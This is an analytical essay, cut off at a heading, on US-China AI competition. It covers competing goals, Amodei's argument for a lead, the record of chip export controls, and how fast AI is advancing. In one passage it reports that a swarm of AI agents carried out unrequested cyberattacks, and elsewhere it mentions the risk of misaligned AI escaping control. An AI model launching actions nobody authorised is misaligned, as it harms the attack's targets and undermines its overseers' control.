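Goldman and Grossman (2026) make a related complaint that militaries racing to deploy AI are in "the wrong race". They propose that militaries instead pursue analytic superiority, an advantage in collecting and processing data, building models from it and putting those models into military systems. This is a better measure than the number of deployments, but it is still an intermediate one, because the enemy may be able to jam the data links or fight in a way that the data did not cover. A test closer to the final goal would use repeated war games of a specific conflict, such as a blockade of Taiwan, to assess whether the attacker could expect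 to succeed.

Some participants care most about values. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) warns that experts who focus on military and economic competition often miss how differently China and the United States approach AI's deeper implications. Kahl and Mitre fear that China will export digital authoritarianism, including tools for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, along with its infrastructure.

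This end depends on technology carrying its maker's politics, which is only partly true. An autocrat can buy American cameras and cloud services. A newspaper in a free country can download a Chinese open-weight model and retrain it to discuss Tiananmen Square. Market share is therefore a poor measure of whether liberal values are prevailing. A better measure is what governments do to their citizens with AI, and it has to include the home country. If the United States won every technological contest with China by adopting mass surveillance, it would have lost by this standard.

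Coexistence without catastrophe is the only one of the seven ends that both countries can fully reach together. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. An arms race is usually seen as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The dilemma disappears if racing alone is also worse for a state than mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner would probably lose control of what it had built. Each side would then want to hold back as long as it believed the other was doing the same. So this end depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is to its own maker. A leader who thinks the danger is small will see an agreement mainly as a chance for the other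 side to cheat.

A definition of winning also needs measures of success other than the absence of catastrophe, since years without one could be due to luck. Officials could count near misses, or check whether the two countries tell each other about serious AI incidents.

### Five races and an uneven result

Kahl and Mitre distinguish five races, which correspond roughly to these ends and help show that one country is unlikely to reach all of them. The race to innovate is about the frontier, where they consider the American lead narrow and fragile. They would protect that lead with energy, talent, export controls and better security at laboratories. They judge the American position in the other four races far more precarious.

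In the race to bring AI into national security organisations, American agencies lacked early access to the latest models and bought technology slowly, while the Chinese state directs civilian firms to support its armed forces. The Pentagon's later 30-day target for fielding new models addresses part of this problem. In the race to bring AI into the economy, American firms excel at software but trail in manufacturing. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. Beijing sees automation as a remedy for an ageing workforce, whereas Americans worry that it will cause mass unemployment. Kahl and Mitre recommend tax credits and grants for AI in industry, along with retraining and stronger unemployment benefits.

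The fourth race is to build the world's AI infrastructure, and Kahl and Mitre want public finance to help American firms compete in developing countries. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre propose crisis simulations and limited cooperation with China, which could start with sharing information on AI incidents and best practices for safety. This race doesn't fit well with the other four because the only way to win it is for both sides to stop, and moving fast in the other four makes it harder to avoid.

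Kahl returned to the subject in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). According to its subtitle, neither country can achieve true dominance. Kahl foresees an uneven world with two AI powers. The main American advantage is in compute. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to the article. That allows American firms to train larger models and serve more customers.

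If Kahl is right, the United States could achieve only some of the seven ends. It would fail Sacks's 80 percent test and would never be the only country with superintelligence for long, but it could still grow richer, deter attacks, keep its liberties and avoid a catastrophe. Whether an official could report success would therefore depend on whether they had promised dominance or security and prosperity.

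### Amodei's case for a lead, and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made one of the most influential arguments that the democracies must stay ahead, but his reasoning changed in 2026. In January, he thought that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the appeal.

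Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps. First, laboratories would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

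Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. If they slowed down more than that, China would pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would pose a grave danger to the world for two reasons. Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent. And if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

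In this argument, the purpose of a lead is to provide time for work on safety. That purpose is clearer than those most advocates of a lead have offered, and it allows a rough check. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Most recent estimates put the American lead at two to nine months. If the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, China would draw level before they had gained even a year. To gain more time, they would need to lengthen the lead first or reach an agreement with China. They might also gain more time if Chinese laboratories depend on imitating American models, as Anthropic maintains, because slowing American development would then slow those laboratories too.

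Critics have attacked the argument from opposite sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states one objection in its title. Amodei's limit answers this objection in principle, since a slowdown that uses up only part of the lead leaves the United States ahead. But the limit works only if someone can measure the lead, and estimates of it differ by a factor of three or four, which makes them a poor guide to how much time the United States can safely give up.

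Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the case "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei moves from the premise that China might lead in AI to the conclusion that it could dominate democracies militarily, without explaining the steps between. Military drones require minerals, factories, engineers, supply chains and units trained to use them. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard thinks the important thing is a material difference in what one side can do to the other, such as cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from. This is much the same as Lohn's broken chain objection, and Amodei needs to answer it.

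Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is less convincing, because Amodei claims that Chinese projects will either run the risk of losing control or avoid it and gain military power. A fairer complaint is that the same two possibilities apply to an American lead, and that Amodei trusts American companies more than outsiders have reason to.

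Bauschard's most serious objection concerns China's reaction. FP Analytics warned in a March 2025 report that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Amodei sees a large lead as a safety margin, but Beijing could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. If so, a lead meant to make the world safer could become more dangerous as it grows, at least until it is too large to challenge.

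A third group of critics denies that a lead is worth having on these terms. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that a US-China AI arms race could have no winners. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the rivalry for damaging global supply chains and impeding an international framework for safe AI. These critics have a good case that the costs are real and that advocates of racing tend to leave them out. But high costs alone don't show that the country in second place would be safe. To answer Amodei fully, the critics would have to show that a Chinese lead would be tolerable or that China could not obtain one.

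Amodei's plan also has a difficulty in its third step. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An American government that insists on keeping its lead may therefore be unable to get the agreement that would gain the most time. It would have to decide whether its goal was the lead or safety.

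### Does a contest without a finish line need an end state?

Many strategists would call the search for an end state a mistake. CNAS points out that AI is a long effort across a whole society and, unlike building a nuclear weapon or landing on the Moon, has no clear endpoint. NSI, a research firm, goes further and calls the traditional ideas of "victory" and "end state" antithetical to competition in this century. It describes success as a temporary relative advantage that needs constant reinforcement in the areas that matter. No country can be competitive at everything, so a government also has to decide where not to compete.

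In a 1972 paper for RAND, Andrew Marshall advised the United States to prepare for a long competition with the Soviet Union and to set American strengths against Soviet weaknesses. The Alliance for Securing Democracy cites this advice in applying his approach to AI. Marshall's approach still required the United States to assess the balance of forces and clarify its goals before choosing where to compete.

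American policy toward China has divided experts along similar lines. In their 2019 essay *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who both later served in the Biden administration, argued that Washington should seek a steady state of coexistence on favourable terms rather than hope for a definitive end like that of the Cold War. In 2024 Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher countered in *No Substitute for Victory* that the United States should try to win the competition, not just manage it. To them, victory meant China's rulers giving up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people exploring less repressive ways of governing themselves.

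Each side has identified a weakness in the other's argument. Without an end state, a government can't tell when it has done enough, and may keep controls and subsidies in place out of habit. Voters and allies may also tire of a contest that nobody expects to finish. But if the end state seems to require the fall of the rival's government, the rival will resist any step toward it, including steps it might otherwise have accepted. A China that expected American superintelligence to end Communist rule would have little interest in a joint safety agreement that left America ahead.

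A goal can be definite without being final, which makes the choice less stark. The US Federal Reserve, for example, will never finish the job of keeping inflation at 2 percent, but anyone can see when it is failing. Four of the seven ends could work this way: a lasting lead, a favourable military balance, the protection of political values and coexistence. For each, a government could set a minimum below which it will act and an upper level above which it will stop pushing. It might, for instance, want enough of a lead to repair the software in its power grid before a rival can attack the grid, and agree to spend any further months of lead on safety tests. Advocates of managed competition usually leave out the upper level, though it is how a rival would learn what it need not fear.

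This solution assumes that the contest will continue. If the first country to develop superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, the contest would be over, and a government that had aimed only to manage it could lose permanently. Kahl's uneven world of two powers and the IAPS paper's scenario of unrivalled dominance call for different ends, and which is more accurate depends on how AI develops.

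## The means, with chip export controls worked through

Whichever end a government chooses, it has roughly six kinds of instrument for pursuing it.

| Instrument | What it acts on | How it should help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building compute and energy supply | One's own capacity | Laboratories train larger models and serve more customers | Power, water or local consent runs out, or an enemy attacks the sites |
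| Denying inputs | The rival's capacity | The rival trains fewer or weaker models | The rival smuggles, substitutes or retaliates |
| Protecting weights and know-how | The speed of copying | The rival has to repeat the work | Spies steal weights, or the rival distils from a product anyone can buy |
| Exporting the stack or releasing open weights | Foreign customers' choices | Sales, influence over standards, dependence | Customers mix suppliers, or take what is free and owe nothing |
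| Adopting AI in the armed forces and the economy | Productivity and fighting power | Good models become wealth and security | Organisations change slowly, field unreliable systems or come to rely on foreign models |
| Steering laboratories by procurement and law | What private firms build and whom they sell to | Firms serve public ends | Firms lobby, and officials depend on them for information |

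The United States uses all six means, and they sometimes work against one another. It has a large lead in building. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had only three of the about 60 largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026. But *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that the same infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread on.

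Firms are hard to steer partly because they know more than officials do. In late 2025 the US government wanted to know what had happened to the chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, so it asked Nvidia to audit Megaspeed. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

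### How the instruments interact

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how these instruments affect one another. It defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The model is a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show which quantities raise or lower others. It builds up from a cabinet of servers to a data centre and then to a nation's total compute, which the paper assumes determines the nation's power in AI. It represents sovereignty by two shares, the share of that compute that the nation controls itself and the share of its frontier models that it made itself.

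The model centres on a loop called growth and underinvestment. As a country uses more AI, some input becomes scarce, whether chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. The scarcity prompts investment, new capacity arrives after a delay, and use rises again. If the capacity comes too late, the shortage stops the growth.

A country needs all of these inputs together, so the scarcest one limits how much it can use the others. For example, a country with a million AI chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, needs 1.5 gigawatts to run them all. If its grid can spare only 1 gigawatt, a third of the chips sit idle, and buying more of them adds no computing power.

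A rival therefore does the most damage by targeting whatever is already scarce. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories have enough energy but too little compute, denying them chips should hurt more than denying them anything else. The United States has the chips, so an enemy might prefer to attack its data centres or their power supply. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. They add that an adversary could stir up the local opposition that data centres already face. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* gives a similar warning about adversaries who want to harm a rival.

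The loop also shows why denial can backfire. A shortage of chips slows China down, but it also gives China a reason to invest in making its own. Which effect is larger depends on how long it takes to build a chip industry compared with how long the denial has to last. Clancy and Naugle cannot yet say which is larger, because they have not turned the diagram into a quantitative simulation. They also leave out advances in chipmaking and model efficiency, two of the main ways a country short of chips could cope.

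### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

China has used open weights to reach customers, including American ones, whom it could not easily have won with chips or data centres. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month investigation of this trade. The committees found that American companies already use Chinese models widely because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

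Airbnb says its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, says it has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending statistics would miss nearly all of this use.

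Like Anthropic, the chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation. They cite federal investigations into major Chinese developers that used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to reach American models. They believe Beijing is deliberately using open weights to make the world dependent on Chinese technology, and is covering the developers' losses with state funds and subsidised compute.

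The committees compare the situation to Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going straight to China. Beijing's leverage would come from later versions, since companies can keep the copies they have. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take six months. That would be a nuisance, but a much smaller problem than Huawei was.

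In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model. A strategy of using a one-year lead to repair vulnerable software looks weaker if defenders get only five months.

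The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The ban would reduce dependence on Chinese models but make AI more expensive for the firms it covers. That would work slightly against the government's goal of faster adoption, at least until a good American substitute exists.

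### Four years of chip controls

Washington has relied most on denial, and its chip controls have been in place long enough to judge. Officials have defended both the controls and their relaxation by citing four ends: slowing China's military, holding a lead in AI, keeping China dependent on American technology, and earning revenue.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It said that China used such chips for advanced weapons and military planning. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan had stated a broader goal of keeping as large a lead as possible in basic technologies such as chips. To slow China's military, a government has to control who buys the chips, but to hold a national lead it has to limit how many China as a whole gets.

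The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that were slower only at exchanging data. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), above the main threshold of 4,800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries through which chips might reach China.

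Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP was only about 2,400, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running models after training. BIS had the same ends in 2023 as in 2022, but its formula didn't count memory speed, so Nvidia could still sell the chip.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies could buy fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China remained shut out. The stated goal, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), was to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting responsible foreign buyers have American models and chips. In effect, the United States would share its lead with allies on its own terms. In May 2025, after protests from industry and foreign partners, the Trump administration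 announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not fully define one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The emphasis moved to selling American technology abroad.

Between April and August 2025, the administration treated the H20 chip first as a military danger, then as a source of leverage, and then as a source of income. In April it required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales, and cited the risk that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States wanted to sell enough to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In August the government arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

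Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump offered a better chip, the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, and said the government would take 25 percent of the sales. The ends were again revenue and dependence. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters must certify that there are enough chips for American customers, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

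Throughout this period, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. BIS moved against this on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP of computing, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work among them.

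BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports two large exemptions, one for companies headquartered in the United States and another for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

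This time the main end was to keep the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The government had cut off much of the supply of rented chips, yet Bessent said that China could still buy H200s under licence.

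### What the controls have done to China's compute

The American advantage in compute is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that American buyers acquired 78 percent of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent for the whole period since 2022. China has about 10 percent of the compute but 18 percent of the chips, so the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The controls probably explain much of that difference in quality. They explain less of the difference in quantity, because American companies would have spent enormous sums on data centres anyway.

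China also gets around the controls. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Customs records support the claim about smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap of roughly $3 billion as a sign of smuggled chips. Electricity requirements are another possible sign of smuggling. In a case that led to charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

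Legal sales have been tiny by comparison. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved more than 879,000. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon says both companies have ties to the Chinese military. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China, less than 5 percent of the number approved.

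Liang reports that the 60 or so largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's AI compute. This gives a rough world total of 44 million, of which China's tenth is around 4.4 million. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so the approved chips would have raised China's compute by about a fifth, while the chips that arrived raised it by about 1 percent.

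Bessent thinks China ordered so few chips because its companies are trying to build their own chip stack. He thinks they are probably many years behind. Beijing has also limited imports by licensing them case by case and requiring most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

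Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. A domestic share can rise simply because imports have stopped, so the number and quality of the chips China makes would be a better measure of its self-reliance. If Sullivan is right that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, it is still far from self-reliant.

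### The verdict depends on the end

If the end was to keep China dependent on American chips, the policy has failed. A country becomes dependent on a supplier only if it agrees to buy, and Beijing held back when Washington offered the H20 and then the H200. Those who favour sales could reply that Beijing had already learned from the 2022 rules not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, but if so, offering more chips now is unlikely to restore the old dependence. Chinese laboratories did, however, come to depend on rented American chips. The November rule finally uses that dependence, and will probably end much of it.

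Judged by revenue, the controls are a loss. Even the relaxed policy earned little, because the chips sold poorly. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 40,000 H200s bring in $1.2 billion, and the government's 25% share is $300 million. If China had bought all the chips that BIS approved, sales would have been about $26 billion and the government's share about $6.6 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the controls have slowed China's military, since little public evidence shows how much compute it has or needs, but the signs are not encouraging. An army can do a good deal with a few thousand chips, and smugglers can supply that many even if the controls stop most of the trade. Zhipu produced its model for cyberattacks despite being on the Commerce Department's blacklist. The US government has also approved 150,000 chips for a company with military ties, so it is no longer giving much weight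 to slowing China's military. The controls may still prevent China from using AI on a very large scale in a war, such as by running millions of agents at once, but nobody has tested that.

The controls look best as a way to hold a lead. In December 2026, *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compared two policies. Under the transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud firms. Under the strict policy, Washington cuts off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. For each policy, Rhodium estimated the ratio of installed US compute to all the compute available to Chinese firms.

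| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Stricter enforcement roughly doubles the 2027 ratio, which would otherwise be about 6. This fits Grunewald's estimate, because halving a rival's compute doubles the ratio. Enforcement can't recover chips already smuggled into China, but it can cut off access to rented ones. The best argument for the controls is therefore that they have never been properly tested. China gets nearly half of its compute through loopholes that Washington could narrow, and its own factories can't yet make up the difference. People who, like Amodei, want a lead so that they can slow down for safety have a further reason to support the controls.

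Jensen Huang and others argue instead that tighter controls will only speed up China's path to self-reliance. The assumptions most favourable to Huang are that strict controls guarantee rapid growth in Chinese chip output and a transactional policy guarantees slow growth. On Rhodium's figures, the American advantage in compute in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and under any milder assumptions it would be larger under strict controls. So the self-reliance argument doesn't show that controls would shrink the American lead by 2030. It could still be right about the 2030s, if the controls gave China an industry that eventually outproduced America's, or if Chinese output grew even faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case.

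The most important of opponents' other good arguments may be that China can withhold inputs too. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. It suspended them in exchange for a one-year suspension of Washington's rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments have since extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Rhodium thinks fear of retaliation is one reason Washington will probably not commit fully to either policy. The result could be controls strict enough to drive China toward self-reliance but too loose to hold it back much in the meantime.

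A lead in compute also matters little if Chinese laboratories can match American models without it. They seemed to do so for several years, but Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the controls and a crackdown on distillation may now be setting them back.

People who agree that the goal is a lead can still disagree about the controls, because they disagree about when the lead will matter. Rhodium traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If full automation of that work is close and would give the front-runner a decisive advantage, the ratio in 2027 matters most, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s is an acceptable consequence. If the effects of automation come gradually, the United States might be giving up revenue and goodwill for a few years of advantage that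 it could not turn into anything lasting.

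## How far and how fast AI will advance

Whether the American lead in compute in 2027 matters more than China's chip industry in the 2030s depends on how capable AI becomes and how soon. AI might soon take over the work of improving AI and reach superintelligence within a few years. Or it might become extremely good at some tasks, stay unreliable at others and level off for a time.

A government that expected superintelligence by 2028 would buy compute that its best laboratories could use next year, and would have little interest in a power station due to open in 2032. It would guard weights and training methods as closely as nuclear secrets, since a single theft could give a rival the same power. It would have to decide very soon whether to race or to seek a halt. A government that expected a plateau could spend steadily for a decade on chip factories, electricity and adoption. It would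 gain little from secrecy, because rivals would catch up once the best systems stopped improving, and it could take its time testing systems before relying on them.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The argument that superintelligence will arrive soon rests mostly on recursive self-improvement. A laboratory uses AI to write code, suggest ideas and run experiments, which helps its researchers find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a more capable model from the same chips. The new model does a larger share of the next round of research, so that round takes less time.

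Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations fits into two years. If each takes three times as much work as the one before, the next ones take 18 and then 27 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers faster.

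Compute limits how much AI can speed up AI research, because laboratories need it both to train models and to test ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must speed up researchers' work to double a laboratory's overall rate of progress. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If growth in compute used to supply half of all progress and continues at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If experiments need labour and compute in equal measure, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for all this, Cotra guesses that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work about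 ten times as fast. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Bottlenecks could slow progress more than Cotra's formula implies. The formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, but some steps in research may be impossible to speed up. A discussion of a model by Kwa, a researcher at the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the extreme case for coding. If half of a team's time goes to other work, and that work can't go any faster, even instant coding can at most double the team's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

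The supply of compute is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work. Laboratories may therefore be able to run plenty of AI agents as researchers before they have enough compute to test the agents' ideas.

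A lack of data may also limit progress. A model can practise mathematics endlessly because a computer can check the answers, but it has few examples of running a factory or negotiating a treaty to learn from, and feedback on those tasks is slow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Those who expect fast progress think automated research will fix this weakness too.

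### Evidence of speed, and of unevenness

The most striking evidence of how fast AI is advancing comes from mathematics. Epoch AI runs a benchmark called FrontierMath, and Tier 4 is its hardest set of problems. The best model scored about 5 percent on Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). It also solved the only problem left in the set that no AI had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

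AI also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In September OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

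The most direct evidence on the self-improvement loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

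*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and dropping to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But even the lower figures would mean that AI research is speeding up, and the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

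The same models remain uneven in ability. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text.

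Small error rates matter because most jobs have many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time (0.97^20), unless it catches its own errors.

GPT-6 Astra shows how uneven AI's abilities can be. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On a broader index, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found it no better than OpenAI's previous model. Scores also depend on how a test is run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7 percent with its standard set-up.

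Officials who are waiting for AI progress to plateau may have trouble recognizing when it does. Once a model scores 98 percent on a test, its results on that test can't show whether progress is speeding up or stopping. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

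### Three forecasts and their reasoning

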